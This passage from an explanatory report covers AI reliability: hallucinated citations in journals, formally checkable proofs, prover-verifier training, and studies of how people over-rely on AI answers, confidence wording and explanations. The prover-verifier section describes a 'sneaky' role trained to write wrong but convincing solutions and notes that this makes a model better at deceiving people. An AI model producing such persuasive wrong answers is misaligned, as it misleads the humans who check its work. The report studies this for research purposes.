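Invented references have increased similarly in scientific journals, with a delay. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports two audits by a team at Columbia University. In biomedicine, one paper in 277 contained an invented reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. In the physical sciences, engineering and computing, the share rose from one in 1,600 to one in 435. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that biomedical papers typically take 100 to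 200 days from submission to publication. The papers published in early 2026 therefore reflect the models of 2025.

The number of invented references is uncertain. The biomedical audit flagged 4,046 in just over three years, whereas *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates at least 146,932 in 2025 alone. Yin's audit includes papers that no journal has reviewed, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A sharp rise after 2023 makes language models the most likely cause, but the audits don't prove that they wrote the references, since authors and fraudulent publishers also produce false ones.

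### Reasons that a machine can check

A program can catch most invented references with little effort by looking up whether each source exists, but it makes mistakes. In the Columbia team's audit of the physical sciences, engineering and computing, a program checked 21.6 million citations and flagged 1,135. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that two experts examined 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. About one flag in seven was therefore a false alarm, so an editor who rejected papers based only on these flags would treat some honest authors unfairly.

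Unit tests and formal proofs can also serve as justifications. A reader who receives them with the answer can run the tests or the proof checker without having to judge whether the argument is convincing.

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI released in October 2026, presents 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and most readers can trust one of those only if a specialist has worked through the argument. If that took a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years for all 722.

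A formal proof still needs an expert to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. In Lean, for example, natural numbers can't be negative, so 300 − 500 equals 0 when subtracting them. A theorem that uses this subtraction may differ from the one a reader has in mind. But checking a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking a long proof, which the software does.

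The insurer can ask the assistant to support a letter about water damage by quoting the clause it relies on, since a formal proof isn't possible. The specialist then has one paragraph to read instead of the whole policy.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that others find easy to check. Training only for correct answers may make the reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge.

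Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a high reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
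3. The researchers add both kinds of solution to the verifier's training examples and start again.

Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn to write whatever a weak verifier scores highly, much as an assistant learns to write what a reward model scores highly. The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, and the next round of training corrects some of them. Helpful solutions then have to pass a verifier that is harder to fool.

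Over the rounds, the verifier became more robust. Human judges with limited time also became more accurate at assessing the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their judgements. But they became less accurate at assessing the sneaky ones, so the same training also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. A company would have to make sure that only the helpful role reached its customers.

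Training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. If training for correctness alone raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, training for checkable solutions would raise it to about 70%. The less accurate model could still be a good choice where someone checks every answer, because a specialist can catch an error in a clear solution, but the more accurate model is better where nobody checks.

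The experiment used school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer, and models from 2024. It also rewarded solutions for being convincing and correct, not for recording how the model found them, so it produced better justifications but not necessarily more faithful explanations. An insurer would first need a large set of letters that specialists had marked as right or wrong, and its verifier would learn any mistakes in those marks.

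## How people use confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score, explanation or citation improves a decision only if the reader acts on it sensibly. Developers usually assume that people will use such information to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have tested this by showing volunteers questions, an AI system's answers and different kinds of supporting information, then recording which answers they accept. The information often changed how many answers volunteers accepted without making them much better at picking the right ones.

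### Reliance and trust

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting right output. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong answers that a person accepts.

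Suppose the insurer's claims specialist reviews 130 answers, of which 60 are right and 70 are wrong. The specialist accepts 57 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance is 3/60, or 5%, and over-reliance is 28/70, or 40%. Neither figure means much alone, because a specialist who accepted every answer would have 0% under-reliance and 100% over-reliance.

People who agree with an AI system may not be relying on it, since they might have reached the same answer without help. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with medical questions in which participants who saw the AI's answers agreed with them 81% of the time, while participants who never saw them gave the same answers 58% of the time.

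Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude. A specialist may trust the assistant and still check a letter because a mistake would be serious, or distrust it and accept the letter because the workday is ending. Kim and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, separately from what participants did. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people became less willing to use it in future (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale), but their opinion of its competence and honesty hardly changed.

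### What people infer from an answer's wording

Most users of a chat assistant never see a confidence score, so they have to judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. In the study, 301 people in the United States each received 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

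In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The researchers also computed each model's own confidence, from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and with P(True) for trivia. The table shows how well each set of scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, as AUROC:

| Model | Model's own score | Participants' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
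| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The participants did only slightly better than chance (0.5), although the models' internal numbers contained much more information. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at this. With GPT-3.5, the average gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points, the same as for everyone else.

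In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the certainty of its wording for the other 179 participants. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the version with no reasons.

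The certainty of the wording had a strong effect. The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its own confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low confidence score. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations. This result is a simulation, because no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

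Better estimates still didn't lead to better answers. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A claims specialist with the policy at hand can use a warning much better than a customer who has no one to call.

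### Expressing doubt

Small changes in wording can change behaviour a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between doubt and certainty is much too large for that. These figures show that people respond to the wording, but they don't measure whether people's decisions improve.

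Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. One group had no AI. The others also saw answers from a fictional search assistant adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong by design. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in one and "It's not clear, but it seems" in the other.

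| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The smaller gain from impersonal wording could be due to chance. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than people without the AI, because the AI was so unreliable. When it was wrong and expressed no doubt, 33% of people answered correctly, compared with 65% of those who worked without it. When it was right, 89% answered correctly, compared with 78%.

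These last figures give a rough estimate of how much a more accurate AI would help. If the AI were right 85% of the time, like the insurer's, people who used it would be right about 80% of the time (0.85 × 88.5% + 0.15 × 33.0%), compared with about 76% for people without it. The AI would help if it were right more than about 75% of the time. This assumes people would accept its answers as often as they did in the experiment, but they might accept more if it made fewer mistakes.

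The researchers assigned doubt at random in this experiment, so it carried no information about which answers were wrong. It helped by making people more careful in general, which raises accuracy when half of the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the AI's wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 points on the right ones. With an assistant that is right 85% of the time, random doubt would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points (0.15 × 8.4 − 0.85 × 3.0). If the insurer showed doubt only on the answers that the calibrated scorer A rates at 0.46, of which 54% are wrong, accuracy on those answers would rise by about 3 points. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are uncertain, but they suggest that doubt is useful only if it appears mostly on wrong answers.

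### Explanations can make people agree more

Before 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost all of these experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and people with the AI's help 75%. When the gap is this large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their accuracy, so an explanation can help even if they pay no attention to its content.

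Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, and for the exam it was a short written argument. Each condition had about 100 participants.

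On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other two tasks, the AI's help also improved accuracy, but explanations didn't significantly improve it further.

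The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and, on two of the three tasks, less accurate when it was wrong. The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task, so participants learned to ignore it.

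The researchers also tried explanations that varied with the AI's confidence. When the AI's score was low, the display highlighted the evidence for both answers instead of just the recommended one. People agreed less often with the doubtful recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. On the reviews, using explanations written by a person instead of the AI made no significant difference either.

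Everyone who got help from the AI saw the confidence score along with the recommendation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the score contributed to the gain over people working alone. Bansal and colleagues also used a small text classifier whose scores they had recalibrated. Overconfident scores would presumably be less useful.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation gives them little reason to check the answer. Explanations should reduce over-reliance only when the task is hard and checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task.

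Five experiments tested this with 731 people in all, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the display also highlighted the path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in small or medium-sized ones. People's accuracy also rose in the largest mazes. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size.

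Other versions of the explanation support the same account. Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" describe the same path but are tedious to follow, and they worked no better than giving no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer when the mistake is obvious.

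Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced over-reliance in one experiment, in which participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other. An insurer that pays reviewers only for speed should expect them to check less.

The mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible error. An assistant that copies last year's deductible can quote a clause that matches its answer, and a specialist would notice the mistake only if the display also showed the document's date. A fluent explanation that isn't faithful may contain no visible error, and reading it carefully could take longer than looking up the deductible.

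### Do people and AI do better together?

Results vary so much between experiments that it is useful to average them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with an AI to people working alone, and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, does the same for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers.

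Both report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. If people's scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 would be a gain of 5 points. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| People with AI, compared with | 2020–2023, mostly older kinds of AI | Generative AI |
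| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The pattern is the same for generative AI, and because the ranges in the second row overlap, there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the newer results include a test of the AI alone, so the −0.35 is based on far less evidence than the 0.53.

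In the older experiments, the result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for different tasks. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

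Neither displaying confidence nor adding explanations made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the newer one, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Explanations may have improved, or they may lead people to accept more answers from an AI that outperforms them, as in the experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised. The comparison can't show which, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

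AutoAnalysis has other limits. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably out of date. Its average combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it is a poor guide for any particular hospital, law firm or software company. Most of the experiments described above used people paid to do small online tasks. AutoAnalysis found that such workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so professionals may do better than these experiments suggest.

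### Reviewing the insurer's doubtful answers

The insurer can have its specialist review the answers with the lowest scores before customers see them. Scorer A's lowest group has 130 answers, 70 of them wrong. Suppose the specialist corrects 42 of the wrong answers, misses the other 28, and changes 3 right answers to wrong ones. The number of right answers rises from 830 to 869 (830 + 42 − 3), or from 84.7% to 88.7%.

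That leaves 111 wrong answers. The specialist missed 28 and introduced 3, and nobody checked the other 80 because their scores were higher. Even a specialist who never made a mistake would raise the total only to 900. Training the specialist can't fix those 80 errors, but a scorer that ranked more of them near the bottom could. The 80 probably include many of the model's consistent errors.

Errors can be much more concentrated among low-confidence answers than in this example. Bansal and colleagues' classifier made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, and checking the 25 answers with the lowest confidence would have covered seven of them. The eighth would still have been hard to find because its confidence score was high.

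The score makes the insurer's review worthwhile. If the specialist checked 130 random answers instead and did equally well on them, the number of right answers would rise by only about 6, rather than 39.

Checking everything isn't the solution either. Suppose the specialist always corrects 60% of wrong answers, spoils 5% of right ones and takes ten minutes per answer:

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Hours |
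| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.46 | 130 | 70 | 42 | 3 | 39 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 250 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 30 | 18 | 28.5 | −10.5 | 100 |

Reviewing the top group would take 100 hours and make the answers worse, because so many are already right that reviewers would spoil more answers than they fixed. With these rates, review helps only if more than about 8% of the answers are wrong (0.05/0.65). This resembles the finding that people lower the quality of decisions when the AI is better than they are. The real rates could also differ between groups, since a specialist who has just read 50 correct letters may check the next one less carefully.

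The specialist's time per additional right answer also rises quickly, from about 33 minutes in the lowest group to just over two hours in the middle group. Whether that time is worth spending depends on how serious an error would be, as does the threshold for declining to answer.

### Designs that help and what they cost

Making people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by delaying its explanation, can reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an insurer that chose a display by asking its staff for their favorite could easily choose badly.

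Expressions of doubt are easy to add, but they slow people down. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people averaged 2.23 minutes on a question when the AI expressed impersonal doubt and 1.84 minutes when it didn't. The increase for first-person doubt was smaller and could be chance. Using the AI didn't save time with or without these expressions. People without AI took 1.57 minutes per question, while those who saw its answers without any expressions of doubt took 2.13, perhaps because they read the answer and then checked it.

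Dividing the work between a person and an AI is a promising alternative to having a person approve whole answers. In AutoAnalysis, combinations that divided a task this way did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. This result is a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. For a letter about water damage, the assistant could find the relevant clause and draft the text, while the specialist decides whether the damage is covered.

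The maze experiments suggest that the insurer should also make each check easier. The display could show the draft's deductible next to the customer's current schedule, with the date and amount highlighted. If this cut the time per answer from ten minutes to four, the specialist could review the lowest two groups, 380 answers, in about 25 hours. That is only slightly longer than reviewing the lowest group alone at ten minutes each, and 889 answers would be right instead of 869. An easier check might also catch more than 60% of the errors.

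The specialist could learn about high-scoring errors by checking a small random sample of the answers that would otherwise go out unseen. A sample of 50 from those 850 answers would contain about five wrong ones, and the specialist would find three of them at the same 60% rate. If two of those three letters quote the same outdated schedule, replacing it could prevent many more errors than the specialist would ever find by reading letters.
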